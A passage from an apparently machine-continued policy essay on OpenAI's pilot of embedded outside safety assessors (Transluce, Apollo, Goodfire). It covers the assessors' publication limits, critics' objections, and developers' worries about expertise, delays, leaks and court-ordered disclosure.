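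The public will get less. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack mainly involved such a model. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

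Critics focused on how the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After October's dismissals, that rule might well deter employees from speaking up.

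Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but thought it clearly failed to meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. He was also doubtful about Goodfire. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and its work looked to him like a contractor's. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

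OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The assessors accept that their access is limited but argue that it is still worth having. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could never have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

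This is a reasonable bargain for a first attempt, as long as the assessors use those rights and are prepared to leave if the access doesn't improve. Otherwise OpenAI would get the credit for outside scrutiny without much of the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

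Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms: continuous access for assessors, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a senior employee accountable for the company's response. Assessors would take serious or unresolved problems to a body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. They also think a government body should eventually be told about the worst cases if nobody inside the company acts.

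### Do outsiders know too little, slow things down and leak secrets?

Developers have fair objections to most of these reforms, including that outsiders know little about the models. That seems to be largely a problem of access, since a METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic found weaknesses that the company's own staff hadn't. The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve, because evaluators who move inside a developer have less time for other research, and a few small organizations can't permanently staff every company. Developers could start by pairing outside experts with the insiders who do the work that most needs an outsider, such as checking the monitoring of internal agents.

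Reviews slow decisions, especially when staff have to prepare documents and supervise visitors. But much of an embedded assessor's work can happen while training continues. Skipping scrutiny can also slow work down, as OpenAI found when the Hugging Face attack "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." A company could prevent endless reviews by setting a deadline. If the reviewer misses it, the decision should go to the board, because automatic approval would reward managers for withholding information until time ran out.

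Leaks are the most serious worry. An assessor may overhear something about an unrelated project, and will still know how the company trains its models after the assessment ends. Companies can reduce the risk by requiring assessors to use company laptops, logging their activity, banning them from taking copies away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor under strict rules could be a smaller risk in some respects than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. But these controls can also make the assessor less effective, because staff will be careful about what they say if the company reads all the assessor's notes and escorts the assessor to every conversation.

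An assessor's findings may come out through the courts if lawyers demand them. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny therefore takes on a legal risk that competitors can avoid by refusing. Companies could agree in advance to contest such demands or ask for confidential treatment, but only a rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of refusing.
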